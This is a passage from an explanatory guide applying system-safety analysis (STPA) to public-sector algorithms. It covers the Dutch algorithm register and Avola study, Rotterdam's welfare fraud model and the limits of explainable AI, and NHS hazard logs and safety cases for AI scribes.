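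In the last scenario, the ombudsman or a civil society organisation needs evidence to take the matter to court. The register contains only the word "Yes" beside each of the two assessments. The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment and found no evidence of rights violations in it. But under error metrics, the municipality had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. A freedom of information request would have produced the same answer. One of the governance staff attributed such gaps to a lack of expertise or resources for the assessment, and de Troya and colleagues acknowledge that Bizzomate may have evaluated Avola rigorously without the results reaching the form.

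The assessment's findings existed but did not reach the public, so the municipality could fix this by publishing them. As far as the documents show, no error rate existed, so someone would first have to check a sample of decisions and count the mistakes. If the aldermen rely on the assessment when deciding whether to approve Avola, they too lack an error rate, so they have the power to stop the system but no figure to help them judge when they should.

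De Troya and colleagues conclude that the register alone would not have revealed these hazards. The scenarios support that, but the study cannot settle how much the outsiders added in the workshops, because it had no comparison group of analysts working alone. Much of the evidence about missing feedback came from the assessment, which the municipality gave to the researchers. An experienced analyst with the same document might have found the missing error metrics without any workshop. But participants brought up the outdated records, the doubts about the incident reports and several of the complaint channels.

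The study also covered only one tool, and the researchers themselves merged the six maps into one. They did not approach Avola's developers because their main interest was the register, so it is unclear what Bizzomate tested and what it did with incident reports. No caseworkers took part, so the explanation of why a caseworker might accept bad advice is based on earlier research and on what the participants supposed.

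### What an algorithm register can contribute

By April 2026, more than 500 Dutch public bodies had published over 1,300 algorithms in the national register, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026). Suzie Kewal, the interior ministry's head of AI and algorithm policy, calls registration "just the starting point". The ministry aims for 1,600 algorithms in 2026 and has asked the government's audit service to examine how consistently organisations complete their entries.

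Coverage has been weak. A 2024 study by the Open State Foundation found that government bodies offered some insight into only two per cent of their algorithmic decision-making, according to a research plan by Utrecht's audit office on the city's own algorithms (Rekenkamer Utrecht, 2025). A missing entry therefore does not mean that a public body has no algorithm.

A good entry saves the analyst of a control structure days of asking around by listing the parts, including the data, the legal basis, the human decision-maker and the official route for complaints. It is much less useful for showing how those parts work together. It can record that a caseworker has the final say, but the civil society legal adviser noted that it could not convey the conditions under which caseworkers decide. For example, they may be short of time or have to justify every departure from Avola's advice to quality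 assurance staff.

A register is also a feedback channel, so it needs readers who can use the information in it. De Troya and colleagues cite the Rotterdam Court of Auditors, which concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people from the public bodies that make the Dutch registers and from the watchdogs and oversight authorities expected to use them. She found that the bodies disclosed selectively and that the intended users did not find the registers useful. But she also saw a possible benefit for the public bodies, because filling in an entry can push staff to take more care over the algorithms they use.

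Sources disagree about how much a public body should disclose. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights organisation, wants compulsory registration and published municipal impact assessments, and it rejects the argument that this would reveal sensitive information. De Troya and colleagues consider total access unfeasible because the data are sensitive, source code does not explain a decision without those data, and publishing every document in advance would burden the organisation. These positions conflict less than they appear to, since a municipality can publish an assessment without publishing anyone's file. In Avola's case, publication would have shown a council member that there was no error figure, and she could then have asked for one.

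*The map is not the territory* (2025), a short paper written before the mapping workshops, proposed a compromise in which a register would serve as a gateway, giving a simplified map and directing each reader to fuller information held elsewhere in the organisation. Staff would then not have to try to put everything in one entry. But the proposal depends on the fuller information existing, and the later study found that the documents behind the gateway contained little about Avola's errors and tests.

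The participants' questions suggest some improvements that would take little work. An entry could follow each "Yes" with the date of the assessment, the software version it covered, who took part and the main findings. It could give the error rate and how the municipality measured it, or note that nobody has measured it. It could also name the department that answers requests for information.

### The resident on the map

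The ombudsman's researchers had a more basic objection to the exercise. One called it "a completely different way of thinking" from their own work, which starts from the human interest. The other observed that the meeting between resident and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. They were more interested in what a decision does to a person than in how the system produces it. One of them thought the register gave only an "illusion of explanatory power".

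De Troya and colleagues largely accept this. They agree that a system map cannot convey the human story and is unlikely to address the concerns of the residents affected. They add that using STPA imposes a particular way of seeing whatever is being described. They defend mapping because it gave people an occasion to question each other and the safety experts, who then had to re-examine their assumptions. They therefore consider the workshop worth holding even without a hazard analysis afterwards.

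They had also decided beforehand to work with organisations that act for residents instead of residents themselves. The researchers reason that people can tell they have been wronged without technical or legal knowledge, but often need experts to make their case and get redress. That is a sensible reason to rely on experts in a lawsuit, but a less convincing one when deciding what belongs on the map, because advisers mostly meet people who have already reached one. The ombudsman's files, for example, will not include someone who gave up after the first letter.

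The method can meet part of the objection if analysts check the resident against the same four conditions as everyone else. In the hypothetical benefits office, a claimant wants her payment restored. Analysts can check whether she is able to do anything about it, or whether the appeal form requires a document that only her former employer has. They can also check whether she can see which income figure the office used, and whether she understands that a flag led to the payment being stopped. This check should include the question the ombudsman's researcher asked about Avola, which was whether residents know which data the municipality uses.

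Even with answers to these questions, the office would not know how a month without money affects a family. To find out, it would have to ask people whose payments it had stopped, including those who never complained.

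## Finding unsafe actions and turning them into requirements

In the control structure of the hypothetical benefits office, caseworkers can stop and resume payments. In the third step of STPA, analysts work out when each of these actions would lead to a hazard. In the fourth, they ask why that might happen and use the answers to write requirements for particular people or pieces of software.

### Writing down an unsafe action

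The table applies the four types of unsafe control action to two of the caseworker's actions. Leveson and Thomas say the four types are provably complete. Each type may produce several entries or none.

| Action | Missing | Taken when it should not be | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a payment | She doesn't stop it after confirming that the household has moved abroad | She stops it when her only evidence is an unverified register entry | She stops it before the household's deadline for replying | See "resume" |
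| Resume a payment | She doesn't resume it although the office holds proof of entitlement | She resumes it at last year's lower rate | She resumes it after the rent is due | None, because it is a single instruction |

An analyst could also treat withholding as one continuous action. A late "resume" would then count as withholding applied for too long. The analysis covers the same problem either way.

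A complete entry names the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard. For example, the caseworker (controller) does not give (type) the instruction to resume payment (action) while the office holds proof of entitlement (context), so the office withholds money from a household that has proved its claim (hazard).

The context has to state what is actually true at that moment, or nobody can turn the entry into a rule. Beginners often write a belief or a result instead. "While she believes that no proof has arrived" describes a belief, which is a possible cause and belongs in the fourth step. "Leaving the family unable to pay the rent" describes the result.

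Analysts keep an unsafe action on their list even if a safeguard already exists, because STPA assumes the worst case. An appeals desk may catch most wrongful stops, but it may also have a three-month backlog. If an unsafe action leads to none of the listed hazards, the list of hazards may be incomplete. For example, if an analyst writes that a caseworker sends bank statements to the wrong household and finds no matching hazard, the office probably forgot to list the exposure of personal data.

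Reversing an entry gives a constraint on the controller. Here, the caseworker must resume payment within a set time once the office holds proof.

### Looking for the causes

Leveson and Thomas list four kinds of reasons a controller might act unsafely. The controller may have failed, for example if a caseworker is ill and has no replacement. The procedure may be wrong, for instance if it requires her to wait for a monthly meeting before resuming payments. Another controller may have given a harmful instruction, as when a team leader tells her to clear new flags first. Or her process model may be wrong, so she thinks the household never replied when it did.

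That last scenario is incomplete without the reason she thinks so. Perhaps the household uploaded its payslip to the office's website, which passes documents to the case software only once a week.

Things can also go wrong after a correct decision. The caseworker gives the instruction on Friday, the finance system rejects it because the household has changed banks, and she gets no message.

The most common mistake in this step is to list single causes, such as "late upload" and "staff shortage", without connecting them. A late upload may do no harm if caseworkers phone every household before stopping its payment, but it may leave a family unable to pay its rent if a staff shortage gives caseworkers no time to call. New analysts also get stuck at this step, which is one reason *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure that also helps reviewers find gaps.

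A finished scenario usually suggests a requirement. In this example, the website must pass on each document within an hour and alert the caseworker if it cannot. That requirement needs an owner and a tester. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, mostly vehicles, ships and robots. All 31 papers produced requirements, but only four also produced test cases.

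### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Dutch municipalities pay a basic benefit called *bijstand* to residents who can work but cannot find a job and no longer qualify for unemployment insurance. Municipalities must re-examine recipients periodically, though no more than once every two years. Rotterdam has about 30,000 recipients, and from 2017 to 2021 it used a machine learning model to help choose whom to re-examine.

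After Rotterdam withdrew this model, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) applied a form of STPA to it in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*. The city declined their request for an interview, so they relied on public documents and had to assume some of the relationships in their diagram.

The model was a gradient boosting machine, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model and its code, describes 500 trees, each with up to nine questions about a person. The trees used 315 features, including age, gender, language skills, missed appointments and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. The model gave every recipient a score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated roughly the 1,000 highest scorers each year.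 In 2019 the model led to 22 per cent of the city's fraud investigations.

There is only modest evidence that the model worked. According to the city's own project report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2018), about 40 per cent of investigations of high scorers in the pilot led the city to stop or reclaim benefits, against 30 per cent in a control group. The high-scoring group contained only 151 cases. Later internal documents reported that the model performed 50 per cent better than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist, called it "essentially random guessing" after reviewing its performance curve for Lighthouse Reports.

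Several teams shared the work. Consultants interviewed recipients and recorded the information that later became the model's data. The Testing and Monitoring team selected people for re-examination, and the Reinvestigations team examined them. A municipal research team built the model with the consultancy Accenture, then took over running and maintaining it. A separate team handled complaints, and privacy officers oversaw the use of personal data. The department's management and an alderman were above these teams, and the alderman agreed with the department how many people it would select using the model.

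The control diagram centres on the process of granting the right people the right amount of assistance at the right time. Buszydlik and colleagues treat the consultants, Testing and Monitoring, and Reinvestigations as one human controller. The model is a second controller, which should affect recipients only after staff have filtered its output. The researchers doubt that this filtering worked well, because the scores were biased and the city still based many investigations on them.

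### Five ways for control to fail

The researchers derived five hypothetical scenarios from the diagram. In the first, poor data or unsuitable features go into the model. The city had trained the model partly on people staff had picked through tips and themed checks, such as checks of young men in one neighbourhood. Age was the most important feature, but Lighthouse Reports found only 52 people under 27 in the training data; a representative sample would have had about 880. Many recipients had the language code "0", which the city admitted it did not understand, and they too were over-represented among high scorers.

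In the second scenario, staff cannot interpret the scores. They can exempt a whole group from examination, but they have little basis for challenging one person's score if they don't know what raised it.

The third concerns openness. The city did not tell recipients when a model had led to them being investigated, and it is unclear whether the examiners knew. *Gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 investigation by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that citizens could not see what part the algorithm played.

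The fourth is that complaints reach the city only after the harm has begun. People who need the benefit for food and rent are reluctant to complain, and few could make the case that a score based on 315 features is unfair.

In the last scenario, the city investigates the same person again after finding nothing wrong. If the person's features stay the same, the model will probably give the same high score. Some recipients did undergo several examinations while the model was in use.

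None of the five involves an action that lasts too long or ends too soon, although a reported case could have suggested one. Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), a news story on the Rotterdam model, describes Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill woman of 61. The city investigated her in 2015 and again in 2021, after the model had selected her, and cleared her both times. She said the second case took more than five months to close. An analyst who checked all four types would have asked how long an investigation may stay open.

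### What an explanation can fix

Explainable AI is a group of methods that show why a model produced a result. Public bodies often propose it as a safeguard for opaque models. Buszydlik and colleagues considered the best case, in which explanations are faithful and meaningful, and asked which of the five scenarios explainable AI could address. They concluded that it could reasonably mitigate two, apparently those about interpreting scores and handling complaints.

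Even there, explanations are of limited help. Staff could use one to see how two features act together, but 315 features form 49,455 pairs (315 × 314 ÷ 2). At one minute per pair, checking them all would take one person about 20 working weeks, and the city retrained the model every year. Checking pairs would also not be enough. The profile of a struggling single mother, which Lighthouse Reports found to score high, combines about five features, and there are about 25 billion ways to choose five from 315. Staff could instead consult a simpler model that imitates the original, but the two would never match completely. If the simpler model came close enough to rely on, the city would have little reason to keep the opaque one.

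Researchers often suggest giving recipients counterfactual explanations, which describe a change in someone's data that would have led to a different result. An ideal one might tell a recipient that she would not have been selected if she had attended two more appointments. When the researchers applied one such method to the Rotterdam model, its explanations changed up to 70 features. Some features are also beyond anyone's control, so an explanation based on them can be accurate without giving the recipient anything she can act on. For example, when Ceelie entered her details into a reconstruction of the model, switching the gender from male to female raised her score from just above 0.4 to 0.51.

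Advice would be more useful if it were limited to things people can change, such as missed appointments, which were among the model's most important features. Buszydlik and colleagues think such advice could also encourage people to complain. But they tried only one counterfactual method and did not test any explanations on staff or recipients.

The other three scenarios need different remedies. The city can tell people about the model in a letter. An explanation might lead staff to question a feature, but it cannot establish whether that feature is a fair reason to investigate someone. According to Leiden University (2023), a commission convened by the organisation Algorithm Audit has since proposed norms for this in an advice document prompted by Rotterdam's model. Several of the model's 50 most influential features conflict with those norms. Explaining why someone has a high score also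 does not stop the city from investigating her again.

A simple type of model would not have solved the problem either, because few people could follow even a weighted sum of 315 features. The number of features matters as much as the type of model. Lighthouse Reports also examined Amsterdam's later pilot, which used 15 features that form only 105 pairs.

The two-out-of-five result depends on how the researchers divided up the scenarios, and they acknowledge that other analysts might reach somewhat different conclusions. The result is a count of scenarios, so it does not measure how much harm explanations could prevent.

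The scenario about openness also involves a disagreement over whether examiners should know how the city selected a person. Buszydlik and colleagues want them to know, so that they can spot wrongful selections. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), written for a planned successor to the model, the city states that examiners do not know. Withholding this information may protect people from an examiner who expects to find fraud. The city could get both benefits by waiting until examiners have recorded their findings and then telling them how it selected the person.

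### Repeated investigations, worked through

A simple calculation, which does not reconstruct what happened in Rotterdam, illustrates how repeated investigations can accumulate. It assumes that everyone stays on benefits and that the city investigates 1,000 of its 30,000 recipients in each of two rounds, two years apart. About 21 per cent of a random sample in Rotterdam had some irregularity, including honest mistakes. In the calculation, the model is 50 per cent better than random selection, so it finds irregularities in 31.5 per cent of cases, and it ranks everyone in the same order both times.

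| | Random selection | Model with an unchanged ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated in the first round | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Irregularity found | 210 | 315 |
| Cleared | 790 | 685 |
| Cleared, then investigated again | about 26 | 685 |

Under random selection, each of the 790 cleared people has a one in 30 chance of being selected again in the second round, so about 26 of them would be. The model selects 105 fewer entitled people than random selection in the first round, but in the second round it selects everyone it wrongly selected in the first.

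In practice, the ranking would change, because Rotterdam retrained the model each year and people's lives change. However, 70 per cent of the variables were the same in the 2017–2018 and 2020–2021 versions. Even if only one in five of the cleared people stayed near the top, the city would investigate 137 of them again, about five times as many as under random selection. Buszydlik and colleagues do not give the actual number.

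System safety engineers prefer to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they try to make it less likely, then to control it once it arises, and only as a last resort to limit the damage. An office may need all four remedies, but it should consider the stronger ones before settling for a weaker one.

The city could eliminate most of this hazard by removing recently cleared people from the pool before ranking it. More radically, it could give up risk profiling. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) recommends that states prohibit it in social security. Rotterdam was selecting people at random when it wrote its 2023 assessment, though it was also developing the successor. Random selection removes the model's bias, and repeat selections happen only by chance, but it finds fewer errors. The city told Lighthouse Reports that early detection helps recipients too, because the outcome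 becomes more unpleasant the longer an error continues.

To make repeats less likely, the city could require a higher score before investigating someone again. Buszydlik and colleagues consider this but prefer a transparent administrative rule, which is simpler and easier to hold someone to. They also consider adding small random changes to the data, but these would not affect the scores predictably. Changes designed to mislead the model could, but the city would then be trying to fool its own model.

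An examiner could control the hazard by checking the person's history before sending the first letter, and closing the case if there is nothing new. The city could limit the damage by continuing to pay benefits during the examination. The Pulitzer Center story describes how investigators suspended the benefits of a mother of three in 2021 because she had brought the wrong bank statements. She sent the right ones two days later.

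The next table shows how the first remedy can be developed into a test. The entries are illustrative and don't come from the city or from Buszydlik and colleagues.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | A citizen undergoes an unjust or disproportionate investigation |
| Hazard | The city is investigating someone it has recently cleared, with no new facts |
| Unsafe action | Testing and Monitoring selects a person whom the city cleared less than four years ago, when no new facts have come in |
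| Scenario | The person's features have not changed, so the score is still high. The selection list shows scores but not earlier findings. The selector assumes the person is a new case, and the examiner does not know how the selection came about |
| Requirement | Testing and Monitoring must not select anyone within four years of clearance, by any method, unless a named official has recorded a new fact |
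| Owner | The head of Testing and Monitoring. The research team must supply the clearance dates |
| Test | Before each round, add 20 fictitious high scorers with recent clearances to a trial list and check that none reaches Reinvestigations. Every quarter, compare real selections with all clearances from the past four years |

The four-year period is a political choice. Under the legal minimum of two years, the city could still investigate the same person every second year, whereas fully random selection would lead to an investigation about once every six years on average. The alderman should therefore set the period, after hearing how many irregularities might go undiscovered if it were longer.

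The words "by any method" are there because the model selected at most a third of the people investigated each year. Ceelie's first investigation happened before the model existed, so a filter based only on the model's selections would have missed it.

The requirement could also skew the data used to train the system's successor. Rotterdam planned to train it only on randomly selected cases, to keep out the bias of earlier methods. If the requirement removes cleared people from the random sample too, the sample no longer represents all recipients. Analysts would have to go back to the third step and decide whether to exempt the random sample, which would let a few cleared people be selected again by chance, or to correct for the missing people during training.

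### Common ways to go wrong

The method can produce too many trivial entries. In the benefits office example, two actions produced six entries, and a real office has dozens of actions, each taken in many contexts. A team that gives a server outage the same attention as a wrongly stopped payment may run out of time before it reaches the difficult scenarios. The team can start with the actions that cut off money or open an investigation, and merge entries that lead to the same requirement.

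A requirement may have no effect if nobody is responsible for it. Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. The city's handbook for its data scientists did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The audit office found that responsibility for the algorithm was poorly organised. In July 2021, a city governance document set out who was responsible for what in its high-risk algorithms (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021).

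Teams may also try to fix every problem by changing the model. Making the model more accurate or more readable would not have let recipients know why they were under investigation, or kept their payments going in the meantime. The opposite mistake is to ignore how developers made the model. Of the 31 papers that Qi and colleagues surveyed, 29 analysed only the system in operation. An analyst who did that in Rotterdam could have written good rules for selecting and examining people without finding out that the training data contained only 52 cases of people under 27.

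## Approving a system with a hazard log and a safety case

After finishing an STPA, an office has a list of requirements, each with an owner and a test. Someone must then decide whether the system may go live, and a hazard log and a safety case can support that decision. A hazard log is a maintained record of the hazards, their causes, the controls on them and the people responsible. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

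The National Health Service (NHS) in England introduced standards for this work in 2009. Its hospitals and their software suppliers write the documents themselves, whereas outside researchers did the Dutch analyses described earlier.

### The two NHS standards

The DCB0129 standard covers companies that make health software, and DCB0160 covers the hospitals and other organisations that deploy it. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains that the maker writes one safety case per product and can give it to every customer. Each deploying organisation then writes its own, because local staffing, other software and working habits can create hazards that the maker never saw.

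Both sides appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, who carries out the assessment. The officer works from a risk management plan, which sets out how the organisation will score and accept risks. The findings go into the hazard log, and a safety case report summarises the argument and evidence.

These duties continue after launch. The deploying organisation has to assess the risks of using, updating and decommissioning the software, and the maker has to respond to incidents that customers report. For example, when a hospital switches off a note-writing tool, someone must check that any drafts still inside it reach the patients' records.

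A maker can also make its customers responsible for a control, for example by stating that a clinician must check every output. NHS guidance therefore tells the deploying organisation to look for these controls in the maker's report and put them in place.

Like STPA, the standards aim to find hazards before anyone comes to harm, but they don't require STPA. NHS England's *Clinical risk management standards* lets each user decide how to meet the requirements. A team that has done an STPA can copy its hazards, loss scenarios and requirements into the hazard log as hazards, causes and controls. It must then add a risk score, which STPA doesn't use, partly because Leveson doubts that the probabilities behind such scores are meaningful.

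### A missing allergy in the log

An AI scribe listens to a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to complete the DCB0160 documents before adopting one, and to make sure the supplier has completed DCB0129. The hazards it lists include missing critical information, incorrect information and delayed outputs.

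Suppose an NHS trust, the body that runs a group of hospitals, wants an AI scribe for its outpatient clinics. A patient mentions that penicillin once made her throat swell, and the scribe leaves this out of the note. The hazard log entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The record lacks a drug allergy that the patient mentioned |
| Clinical impact | A later prescriber orders the drug and the patient has a fatal reaction |
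| Causes | The microphone misses the remark, or the model drops it from the summary, and the clinician approves the draft without noticing |
| Existing control | The clinician reads and approves each note |
| Initial risk | Major consequence, medium likelihood: 3 |
| New controls | The record system refuses to save a note until the clinician has filled in the allergy field (owner: head of digital systems). The scribe highlights any remark about allergies that is missing from its draft (owner: supplier) |
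| Remaining risk | Major consequence, low likelihood: 3 |
| Hazard owner | Clinical director for outpatients |

The scores come from a risk matrix, a grid that combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. The standards let each organisation choose its own matrix. This one is from a safety case report published with the NHS's *Core Information Standard*.

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
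|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

One death counts as major and several deaths as catastrophic. Scores of 4 and 5 are unacceptable. A score of 3 is acceptable only if reducing the risk further is impractical. A score of 2 is acceptable if the cost of reducing the risk further outweighs the benefit. A score of 1 needs no action.

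The trust needs an estimate of likelihood to choose a row. In this invented example, it expects 200,000 recorded consultations a year, and in 4,000 of them the patient mentions an allergy that is not yet on record. The scribe omits 40 of these allergies (1 per cent). Clinicians notice 32 of the omissions and miss eight. One in 20 of those eight incomplete records leads to a patient receiving the drug, so the trust can expect 0.4 cases a year. The chance of at least one case in a year is therefore about one in three, which fits "medium", defined simply as "possible".

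The initial score depends on whether the trust counts the clinician's check. Without the check, all 40 omissions would remain, the trust could expect two cases a year, and the score would be 4. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) reports that people interpret "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls", two headings in NHS England's template, in many different ways. The question comes up in all of the 25 or more courses that Safehand runs for safety officers each year. A log should therefore state which controls the initial score includes, or a reader may credit the same check twice.

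The clinician's check is also less reliable than it seems, because an omission leaves no visible error on the screen and the clinician may not remember the missing detail. In the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*, clinicians who use scribes report that they sometimes do not recognise their own notes or do not remember the patient at the next visit. The compulsory allergy field is a stronger control because it works even if the scribe has missed the remark. The MHRA, the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, likewise expects makers to reduce risk through design first and ranks warnings lowest in its guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026).

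### One risk, four scores

A score from 1 to 5 looks more precise than it is, because the matrix above doesn't specify the period or the number of consultations that a likelihood covers. The trust's estimate of 0.4 cases a year can therefore produce almost any result, assuming that each case is fatal.

| What the trust counts | Chance | Row and column | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death from one consultation | 1 in 500,000 | Very low, major | 2 |
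| At least one death in a year | 33 per cent | Medium, major | 3 |
| At least one death in a five-year contract | 86 per cent | High, major | 4 |
| At least two deaths in a five-year contract | 59 per cent | High, catastrophic | 5 |

A project manager who wants approval could choose the first row without writing anything false.

The matrix can also fail to reflect an improvement. Suppose the new controls reduce the number of omissions that clinicians miss from eight a year to one. The trust would then expect one case every 20 years instead of one every two and a half years. The likelihood falls from medium to low, but the score stays at 3.

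A better-defined matrix solves part of the problem. *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance from the UK's Ministry of Defence (MOD), includes bands such as "likely to occur once per year on one site". Fixing the period and place would leave the trust with only one row of the table to choose from. It is fair to use the score only to sort a long list and show which risks need a senior decision, provided that the log gives the estimate beside the score so that a reader can see the eightfold improvement.

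Combining the scores into one figure for the whole system would discard even more information. For example, a scribe with 30 trivial hazards and one lethal one would have a low average score. British guidance on clinical trials, *Risk adapted approach to clinical trials and risk assessments*, warns that people may similarly overlook specific high-risk areas when they assign a risk category to a whole trial.

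None of this makes the underlying estimate reliable, and for scribes there is little evidence to base one on. Patient Safety Learning relays a news report that the regulator received only five reports about such tools through its incident scheme in twelve months. Experts thought many providers didn't know about the scheme or were too busy to use it, so a trust can't conclude from the low number that errors are rare. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* announces an investigation by HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, into how scribes may harm patients, with a report due in summer 2027.

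### From claim to evidence

The log covers hazards one at a time, while the safety case is an argument that the controls together are good enough. For the missing allergy, the claim might be that if the scribe leaves out an allergy, no outpatient will receive a dangerous drug as a result. The supporting argument is that the clinician has to fill in the allergy field, so the record no longer depends on the scribe. Evidence could include a test in which staff try to save notes with the field empty, and an audit of whether clinicians ask the patient or just tick "none known" to get past the screen.

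A reviewer should question most closely whether the evidence supports the argument. Suppose the supplier reports that actors mentioned an allergy in 300 test consultations and the scribe recorded every one. A scribe that omits 1 per cent of allergies would pass this test about one time in 20 (0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049). At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the test therefore only just rules out omission rates above the trust's estimate. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 consultations without an omission. The actors would also need to include people with regional accents, speech impairments or English as a second language, because NHS England warns that scribes may work less well for them.

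The research protocol *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* says that safety cases began in the nuclear industry. It contrasts them with compliance-based approval, where people assume that a product is safe if it follows certain technical standards. A safety case instead has to show that its authors have understood the relevant risks and dealt with them.

A weakness of a safety case is that its writers know the conclusion before they start. A supplier wants to sell the scribe and a trust may already have announced it, so both have reason to look for evidence that it is safe and to stop once they have enough. Even honest people are prone to this confirmation bias. Oskrochi and colleagues describe safety cases that were barely altered templates, or that one organisation had taken from another without adapting them to its own circumstances. They also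 note that safety officers, whose training typically lasts 9 to 12 hours, often have to challenge senior managers during a purchase.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that an explicit argument at least gives critics a specific claim to question, while a tick beside "human oversight" does not give them one. If the safety case says that the clinician's check will catch omissions, for example, a reader can ask how often it does. The reply is sound if a critic reads the document. A trust can arrange this by asking a clinician from outside the project to argue in writing that the scribe will lead to a death within a year, and requiring the project team to answer that argument in the safety case report.

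### How often the documents exist

In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England. Of these, 178 reported 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Only some organisations could say which deployments had safety cases, so the percentages are based on between 8,536 and 9,292 deployments, depending on the question.

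| Safety cases held | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Both the maker's and the organisation's own | 17.3% |
| Only one of the two | 13.3% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The median organisation held both safety cases for 25.6 per cent of its systems. Thirteen organisations held both for every system they used, and the most systems any of these trusts had was 50.

The replies are self-reported, and the organisations used different rules for what to count. Hospital trusts reported anything from three systems to 1,115, and one organisation counted only its five core record systems. Narrow counts leave out software that probably has no safety case, so the true position may be worse. The study did not separate AI from other software. It also did not judge the quality of the documents, so the 17.3 per cent includes any copied templates.

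A missing document doesn't prove that a system is dangerous. A council of NHS safety officers has argued that old systems that have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues give a counterexample, the heart disease risk calculator QRISK2. Errors in one supplier's version went unnoticed for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people.

No national body routinely checks hazard logs and safety cases. In May 2026, HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* reported that national bodies neither oversee nor enforce compliance with the standards, that makers assess themselves, and that some trusts lack the skills to check the makers' work. The investigation covered prescribing software in acute hospitals, though HSSIB thinks its findings may apply to other digital tools. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* describes one exception, a form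 of release for nationally contracted systems in which a central clinical safety group reviews the supplier's hazard log and safety case before authorising it.

DCB0129 and DCB0160 also have less legal force than NHS documents suggest when they call the standards "mandatory", as they often do. Health bodies only have to "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow a standard to require compliance and to bind IT suppliers, and NHS England says future revisions are likely to use these powers. All of its focus groups identified gaps in the standards, including AI governance. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* records that a public consultation ran from 29 June to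 11 September 2026, and a response report is to set out how the standards will change.

The safety of scribes now depends more on these documents. On 29 July 2026, MHRA confirmed that a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. An identical product is a medical device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis". The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected, noting that suppliers previously needed medical device registration to join the NHS's list of scribe suppliers. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* quotes other critics, who say the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess. The list offers limited reassurance, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. For a simple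 scribe, the trust's own safety case may therefore be the only full examination of how the tool will work in its clinics. In *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, NHS England promises to provide example hazard logs during 2026 and 2027.

### Who signs, and on what conditions

The standards make "top management" accountable for the software an organisation deploys. The clinical safety officer can sign to confirm that the hazard log is complete and the safety case's argument is sound. A senior executive with the power to refuse approval, such as the medical director, should then sign to accept the remaining risk. If only the officer signs, the person with the least power over budgets and deadlines is responsible for the decision.

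In the allergy example, the remaining risk score is 3, so the executive must ask whether reducing the risk further is impractical. The trust could have a pharmacist compare a sample of notes with the recordings each week. If that is affordable, the executive should require it before accepting the risk.

Approval can also be partial. NHS England limits pilots of scribes to four months and doesn't exempt them from the standards. In September 2026 a national commission on healthcare AI recommended staged authorisation for new models, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to the plates on a learner driver's car. The hypothetical trust could attach these conditions:

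- The approval covers two named clinics and the version of the scribe that the trust tested. A new version needs a new decision.
- The compulsory allergy field works before the first consultation.
- Clinicians write their own notes for patients with speech impairments until tests have included such patients.
- The clinical director switches the scribe off if a patient receives a drug because of a missing allergy.
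- The approval lapses after four months unless the executive renews it.

The supplier's contract has to make these conditions possible. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter written jointly with the regulator, tells boards to secure rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including updates to the AI model. If a trust lacks these rights, the supplier could replace the model, and the trust would be using a scribe that nobody there had approved.

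## Designing the work of the people who use the system

Many hazard logs rely on a person to check the software's output. For example, a clinician reads the scribe's draft, or a caseworker verifies the flag. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of some systems. System safety treats this checking as a control task, which an organisation has to design as carefully as the software.

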